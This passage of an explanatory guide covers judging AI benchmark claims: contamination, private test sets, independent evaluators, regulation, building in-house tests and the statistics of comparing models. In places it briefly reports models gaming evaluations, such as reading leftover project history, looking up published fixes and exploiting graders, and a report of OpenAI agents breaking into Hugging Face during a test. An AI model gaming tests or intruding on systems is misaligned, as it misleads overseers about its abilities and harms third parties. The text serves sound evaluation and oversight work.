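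The agreement doesn't show that the scores measure coding skill. CAIS and the developers used the same 731 tasks, and OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of them were broken. A model that has memorised a fix can reproduce it no matter who runs the test. An outside tester can stop an agent from looking up answers, as CAIS did, but later testers may not use the repaired version. CAIS published its repaired copy of the benchmark and warned that the official copies in the same testing framework might still leak answers.

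Outside testers can also find out what customers actually receive. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a filter screened every prompt for risky subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps, and that Fable 5 refused them through the API unless the tester had switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

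Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on the science test GPQA Diamond with the fallback and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures moved it from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 correctly answered the other 37.6% of questions in Fable 5's place. The higher score is more useful to customers who will use the fallback, but it partly measures Opus 4.8. The lower score is a poor measure of Fable 5's scientific knowledge because the filter often prevented it from answering.

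### Who sees a private test

The tester doesn't publish the questions and answers in a private test set, so developers can't collect them from the web. The tester sends each question to the model and grades the replies itself. But a commercial model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer receives every question during the test. After that, the test stays private only if the developer doesn't keep or use the questions.

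ARC Prize therefore calls the set it uses for commercial models "semi-private". According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, has 120 semi-private tasks and 120 fully private tasks for final competition scoring. ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain any data from the semi-private tasks, but acknowledges that some may still leak over time. It keeps web search off during tests because a model's search queries could reveal the tasks to other sites.

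Independent testing on private tasks depends on the provider's cooperation. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, so ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model. This protected the tasks but left readers without a verified score.

Keeping only the answers secret gives a test set limited protection. People can solve ARC puzzles, so anyone who had kept a copy of the questions could work out the answers. Missing answers are a much bigger obstacle in research mathematics, although a developer could still hire experts or use a stronger model to find them.

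Repeated use weakens a private test even if no question leaks, because a developer can still use the scores to choose between versions of a model. ARC Prize tells providers that its evaluations are not a development tool, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

It also tracks the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private set has leaked. But the gap can also narrow because models have become good at both sets. If one year's best model scores 90% on the public set and 80% on the semi-private set, and the next year's scores 98% and 97%, the gap shrinks from ten points to one, and either leakage or better models could explain the change.

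Small test sets make such comparisons harder. When outside teams submit their own systems for verification on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within three points of each other. Suppose a system's true pass rate is 50% and its public score is exactly that. On 120 randomly chosen semi-private tasks, the standard error is 4.6 points, so the two scores would differ by more than three points about half the time. ARC Prize matches the difficulty of the two sets, which should reduce the variation, but a system with an honestly reported score could still fail this check by chance.

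### FrontierMath and OpenAI

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows why it matters who else holds a private test. Epoch announced it in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, when other leading models had scored less than 2%. The public learned the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark (Fortune, 2025). Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding.

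In January 2025, after complaints, Epoch explained the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finishing. OpenAI would get only the questions for that set. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid for the problems or to share them with anyone else.

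None of this proves that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. But a developer with the solutions can gain an advantage without training on them, for instance by using the problems to choose between versions of a model.

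The holdout is also small, so if a model scored 25% on the other 250 problems and 15% on the holdout, the ten-point gap could be due to chance.

Epoch withheld a larger share of Tier 4, a later and harder set of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, while Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions for the other 20. Counting any problem solved in at least one of two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI had (11%). The numbers are too small for a precise comparison, but they are reassuring, since a model that had benefited from OpenAI's access should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see.

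OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. Epoch now says so on the benchmark's results page, so readers at least know about it when they see the scores.

### Mistakes that few people can find

Secrecy also limits how many people can check the questions. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch released a corrected version in June. The changes listed in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* affected 42% of the problems:

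| | Corrected | Removed | Share of the old set affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 128 of 300 (43%) |
| Tier 4 | 12 | 7 | 19 of 50 (38%) |

Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, and developers had been quoting scores on them for a year and a half. Outsiders could inspect very few of the problems, and only 12 are public now.

Private graders can also be wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that it had been grading one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem incorrectly. It regraded saved answers and found that GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Tier 4 has 48 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points of a model's score.

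A private test is better protected against memorisation than a public one, but it is not necessarily more accurate. Before relying on a score from a private test, a reader should find out who reviewed the questions, how many reviewers there were, and whether any of them worked independently of the test's authors.

### Four questions about independence

"Independent" can describe anything from a university team that bought its own access to a contractor whose client approves the final report. Four questions help to tell them apart:

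1. Who paid for the work?
2. Who chose the tasks and the harness?
3. Who could block or change the publication?
4. What could the tester see?

The table applies them to CAISI (the US government's evaluation centre), METR (a nonprofit) and Faculty (the AI business of the consulting company Accenture). The last two columns describe their current work inside Anthropic.

| | CAISI | METR | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
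| Payment | US government | METR's own funds; AI companies have given it free model access | Anthropic |
| Tasks and harness | CAISI | METR | Not settled when the companies announced the work |
| Control over publication | The government, and possibly the developer if the model is unreleased | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Probably Anthropic, which reserves approval over new evaluators' reports |
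| Access | A customer's access to public models; more by agreement | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | More limited than METR's |

CAISI doesn't depend on AI companies for its income, and no developer can stop it from testing a model that anyone can buy. Its main weakness is political, because a government that wants its own country's companies to lead has an interest in how their models compare with foreign ones.

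METR's position inside Anthropic is unusually strong. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

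METR still depends on companies for access. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published a report on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit to OpenAI, after pointing out gaps in the data. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that the two groups changed the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had affected some of their decisions. This matters to readers because an evaluator can soften a report without being ordered to.

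Faculty does worst on this test. Anthropic pays for its work directly, and Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may still do careful work, but a favourable report from it would need more supporting evidence.

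The answers can differ between two projects by the same organisation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of METR's model evaluations. The report on GPT-5.6 Sol is labelled "Partnership", while the one on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen is labelled "No company involvement".

Developers that fund a benchmark don't always control it, either. ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* discloses that five AI companies sponsored the third version of the foundation's benchmark. Under ARC Prize's policy, sponsors can't see the hidden tasks or delay results, and staff with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it. When ARC Prize tests a model before release, it commits to publishing the results within 30 days of the release. An academic panel reviews the policy but not every result, so readers still have to trust ARC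 Prize to follow its rules.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to covering ordinary capability tests. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model, along with its evaluation results. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but don't have to publish it. They must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Open-source models are mostly exempt from both duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

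Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, to identify and reduce severe risks. The Act itself doesn't require an outside evaluator for these tests.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Under the code, evaluators should have adequate access, but much of what that means in practice is undefined.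 Signatories publish a summary of their risk report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out commercially sensitive details. A buyer is therefore unlikely to learn from the summary whether a coding score was sound.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. They must also say how far outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to hire any. Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Act also prohibits false or misleading statements about such risks. Exaggerating a model's score on a coding benchmark would not normally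 break this law, though it might break general rules against deceptive advertising.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, with published safety frameworks and a focus on catastrophic risk, so it too does little to help someone check an ordinary capability claim.

In late September 2026, the leading American developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. The one-page document has no details on how evaluators should work or what they may publish.

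### The pledges to admit evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive made a more specific commitment that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check the company's safety practices and training as well as its finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same.

Anthropic and OpenAI also said that evaluators should control their findings, but two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

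Anthropic has since fulfilled a large part of its pledge. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced METR's access and said that METR would publish its risk assessments. Other evaluators start with less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and evaluators at the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's risk report, is at that level.

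OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. Their assignments differ considerably:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it may publicly explain the limits of its work.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
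- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish what it finds.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

This falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will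 do, but concludes that the program doesn't give them employee-level access.

The assessors' access is the most useful part of the agreement for judging a benchmark score. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors may get training data, evaluation data and intermediate versions of models, depending on the assignment. With these, an assessor could search for leaked test items or count how many versions OpenAI tried before it published a score. None of the four firms has announced plans to do either. Transluce's work comes closest, because it will examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect reward hacking, but it is not about the scores in OpenAI's launch announcements.

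## Testing a model on your own work

An outside check can confirm a developer's score, but it doesn't show how well the model will handle a team's own work. The team can find that out by testing the model on some of that work. Even a small test avoids much of the trouble with public benchmarks, because a developer can't train a model on tasks the developer has never seen.

### Building a small private test

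1. Draw tasks at random from recent work that nobody has published. A software team can use the bugs it fixed in the past few months, with a copy of the code from before each fix.
2. Write the grading rule before running any model, including how to treat timeouts and half-finished work.
3. Give the model the tools and network access it will have in real use, but remove the finished fix from everything it can reach.
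4. Keep the tasks, tests and reference solutions private.
5. Run each model several times on every task, starting from a clean copy each time.
6. Read a sample of the passes, and check any task that every model fails.
7. Retire tasks from the comparison once they become known.

Recent tasks matter because models often do worse on them. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that the same systems, with identical settings, scored much lower on SWE-bench-Live, which collects newer GitHub issues, than on SWE-bench. The best result on the newer issues was 19.25%. Those systems are now old, and the newer issues may be harder for reasons other than being new. But recent work is also closer to what the team will ask a model to do next.

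Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures. This is good advice for improving an agent, but it can make a comparison between models unfair. Suppose two models each solve 70% of a team's tasks but fail on partly different ones. If the team builds its test from the first model's failures, that model will score close to zero, while the second might score 40%. On a random sample of the team's tasks, both would score about 70%.

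With a good grading rule, two experts working separately reach the same verdict. If the rule relies on automated tests, the team should run all of the project's tests. SWE-bench's grader runs only the test files that the original programmer changed, and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* found that 7.8% of the patches this grader accepted failed the project's full set of tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes another useful check, in which each task's author writes a deliberately incomplete solution, which should fail, and a valid solution unlike the original, which should pass.

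Starting each attempt from a clean copy keeps an agent from learning from files left over from earlier attempts. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the project history from previous runs. A task that every model fails every time is probably faulty.

A team that tests a model on the developer's servers should check how long the developer keeps the tasks and whether the developer may train on them. The team can keep the hidden tests and reference solutions on its own machines. A task is no longer a fair test once someone publishes the fix or the team uses the task to improve its prompts. The team can still use such tasks to check whether a new model version fails at something an earlier version could do.

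The workload is manageable. Running two models three times each on 50 tasks produces 300 attempts. If people review one randomly chosen attempt per model and task, at ten minutes each, the 100 reviews take about 17 hours. The reviewers shouldn't know which model produced each attempt.

Even one task can show what a model costs to use and what kinds of mistakes it makes, though one is far too few to rank models. In *The Northern Summer frontier models* (2026), velimattiv describes one such test, in which an agent gets a real request from a company's backlog and a frozen copy of the company's production code. The agent's work has to pass a local version of the company's usual review.

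### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose a team gives models A and B the same 200 tasks, with one attempt at each.

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 116 | 24 |
| A fails | 12 | 48 |

A solves 140 of the 200 tasks (70%) and B solves 128 (64%). To find out whether chance could explain the six-point lead, the team needs only the 36 tasks that just one model solved. If the models were equally good, A and B would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of these tasks, like a coin toss. The other 164 tasks affect the size of the lead, because 12 extra passes are worth six points on 200 tasks but only 0.6 points on 2,000.

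The standard test for paired results like these is McNemar's test, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains. If A alone solves b tasks and B alone solves c, the test statistic is

**χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)**

Here the test statistic is 12²/36 = 4, which gives a p-value of about 0.046. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven between two equally good models. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

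This calculation approximates the coin tosses with a smooth curve. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the exact version to compare two language models on Yiddish. Here, the exact version is the chance of 24 or more heads in 36 tosses, doubled to allow for a lead in either direction, which is about 0.065. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common correction to the formula, which subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it. Here, that gives 0.067.

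A's lead is therefore borderline. If A had failed one of the 24 tasks that only it solved, even the uncorrected p-value would have been 0.063. The team should choose its test in advance so that it can't pick whichever one gives the answer it wants, and the exact test is safer with so few disagreements. The result is still some evidence for A. The 95% margin on the lead is 5.8 points, so A's true lead on similar tasks could plausibly be from almost nothing to about 12 points. Treating the two scores as separate samples would have given a margin of 9.2 points.

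If each model attempts all 200 tasks three times, the team shouldn't count each model's 600 attempts as independent tasks. For each task, it can subtract one model's pass rate over the three attempts from the other's, then average these differences over the 200 tasks. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √200.

### How many tasks a three-point lead needs

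Smaller leads take many more tasks to detect. With one attempt per task, the approximate number needed is

**N = 7.85 × d / δ²**

where d is the share of tasks on which the models differ and δ is the true lead. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the usual 5% threshold. If the models differ on 18% of tasks, as A and B do, the numbers are as follows:

| True lead | Tasks needed |
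|---|---|
| 10 points | about 140 |
| 6 points | about 390 |
| 3 points | about 1,570 |
| 1 point | about 14,100 |

On about 770 tasks, a measured lead of three points would just reach statistical significance. But a model with a true lead of three points would show a smaller one about half the time, so the test would have only an even chance of detecting it. The 200-task test had a similar chance of detecting a true lead of six points. Fewer tasks are needed when the models disagree less often. If they disagree on 10% of tasks, about 870 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point lead.

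*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests reversing this calculation to find the smallest difference a test can reliably detect, then deciding whether the test is worth running. At the same 18%, a test with 200 tasks can detect a lead of about eight points, and one with 50 tasks can detect a lead of about 17. A small team can therefore spot a much better model, but if the test shows no clear winner, the team may as well choose on price and speed.

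### Whether passing the tests means the work is usable

METR has twice checked whether code that passes automated tests is also code that a project would accept. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 points. METR reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, four of which had passed. None of the 15 was ready to merge into the project's main code. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation.

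METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to finish each passing patch. The original programmers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average, so the patches could still have saved time. These estimates are rough. METR's reviewers made them, not the projects' maintainers, and they cover a small number of tasks in projects with unusually high standards.

In the larger study, METR (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted rate is 50%.

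After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Before the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points, which implies that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and 23% satisfied the maintainers.

The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 patches, the Wilson interval for that figure runs from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points, large in either case. Fussiness about style doesn't seem to explain the gap, because METR got similar results when it counted any patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable. Some rejected patches did not fix the reported bug or broke other code.

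METR does not claim that the agents are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard, because the agents had only one attempt, while a programmer can normally revise a patch after a review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so later models may have a smaller gap.

FrontierCode, which the company Cognition released in June 2026, tests newer models. Maintainers of 36 projects helped write its 150 tasks and set the rules a patch must follow for them to merge it. A patch that breaks any of these rules scores zero, and other patches get a weighted score for quality. Lu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

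Opus 4.8 had scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro in Cursor's standard harness. Stricter grading doesn't explain the whole difference. If the model used the same effort setting throughout, its FrontierCode results imply a score of about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks, so difficulty matters a great deal. Some of the grading rules are also debatable. Opus failed one task because it printed a long warning with two different commands instead of one. The warning printed correctly, but its two parts could end up in different places if someone later changed the first command.

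Cognition sells its own coding agent, so it has an interest in how buyers judge such tools. Models may also have raised some of the early scores by looking up published solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the later revision gives zero to runs in which the model did this.

Records of what projects merge are harder to interpret. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that projects merged 41% of the performance fixes written by agents and 80% of those written by people. But people can often merge their own work. Someone other than the author merged 39% of the agents' fixes and 35% of the human ones, so the study is weak evidence that reviewers prefer human code. Projects also reject contributions for reasons unrelated to quality, such as when someone else has already fixed the problem. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which the agent had clearly failed in only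 35.7% of agents' rejected contributions.

A merge doesn't prove that a fix works either. *Merged, Not Measured* found that most tests submitted with merged performance fixes also passed on the old, slow code. A team can easily check for this in its own trial, as FrontierCode does, by running the agent's tests on the original code and confirming that they fail.

An imperfect patch can still be useful. In its February 2026 progress report, METR says recent models appear to speed programmers up, whereas those of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. METR now considers the kind of trial behind these findings unreliable, partly because some programmers declined to take part or left out work they expected AI to speed up. A team running its own test would benefit from recording both whether each patch passed and how many minutes of work it needs before someone would accept it.

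### One claim, judged from start to finish

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in its private code. A developer announces that its new model, Kestrel, scores 84% on FixBench, a public benchmark of 500 bugs from open-source projects, and that a rival called Plover scores 81%. (The names and figures are invented.) The company collects what it can find about the two scores.

| Check | What the company knows | What it doesn't know |
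|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | The developer ran both models with the same scaffold, effort setting and time limit, with one attempt per task, and published the result of every task | How many versions of Kestrel the developer tried |
| Memorisation | FixBench came out before Kestrel's training data ends; Kestrel recited none of 100 tasks from their IDs | How the developer searched its training data |
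| Tuning | Kestrel trained on "a wide range of coding tasks" | Whether any of them imitated FixBench |
| Answer retrieval | The harness deleted the project history | Whether the agents had network access |
| Grader exploitation | The grader ran the tests in a clean container and rejects empty patches | Whether any forged files were inside the patches |
| Faulty tasks | The tests for 40 tasks require details missing from the instructions; Kestrel passed 22 of these and Plover 15 | How many tasks accept wrong patches |
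| Transcripts | The developer published none | How either model passed its tasks |
| Independent testing | A nonprofit got 82.6% for Kestrel with the benchmark's default settings | What those settings allow on the network |

Kestrel passed 420 tasks and Plover passed 405. Kestrel passed 45 tasks that Plover failed, and Plover passed 30 that Kestrel failed. The uncorrected p-value for that difference is 0.083, so chance could explain Kestrel's lead.

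The lead shrinks further without the 40 faulty tasks. Kestrel passes 398 of the remaining 460 (86.5%) and Plover passes 390 (84.8%). Kestrel passes 36 tasks that Plover fails, and Plover passes 28 that Kestrel fails, which gives a p-value of about 0.32. Almost half of Kestrel's lead came from the faulty tasks, which require an agent to guess, remember or look up something.

Selection could also account for some of the lead. If the developer tried ten versions whose scores had errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a correlation of 0.5, the best score would be about 1.6 points too high on average. The nonprofit's 82.6% is a better estimate because nobody chose it for being high. The company shouldn't subtract all these amounts from Kestrel's score, because they partly overlap.

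The nonprofit's result is good evidence that the developer reported its score honestly, but it doesn't show how Kestrel passed the tasks. Kestrel passed 22 (55%) of FixBench's faulty tasks, which is a warning sign because at most a third of the similar SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Dan and colleagues examined could be passed by guessing. FixBench's faulty tasks may be easier to guess, but Kestrel may also have seen the original fixes, in training or during the test. Its failure to recite any tasks does little to rule out that it saw the fixes in training.

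Network access matters most to this buyer because its private bugs have no published fixes for a model to look up. In Cursor's audit, stricter harnesses lowered models' SWE-Bench Pro scores by anything from less than one point to 20.7 points. A drop of 20.7 points would leave Kestrel at about 63%. FixBench's harness already deletes project history, so Kestrel's drop might be smaller, but the company can't estimate it from the published score.

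Tuning is also possible, and the company can best check for it with its own tasks. Given METR's results, even a clean score of 84% would not mean that the company could use 84% of Kestrel's patches unchanged.

The claim is reliable enough to put Kestrel on a shortlist with Plover, but not to choose Kestrel over Plover, pay more for it, or expect it to fix 84% of the company's bugs.

That verdict could change if the company found out whether the agents had network access. If the agents had access, and a rerun without it gave Kestrel 66% and Plover 79%, the company should disregard the claim, because Plover would be the better choice for bugs with no published fix. If the developer showed that both models had run offline, the company could put more trust in the 84% as a measure of bug-fixing, though memorisation or tuning could still have raised the score.

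Even if we knew that both models ran offline, the verdict would not rise to "rely on it", because the lead could still plausibly be due to chance. The two models differ on 15% of the tasks, so a test would need about 1,300 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point lead, and FixBench has 500.
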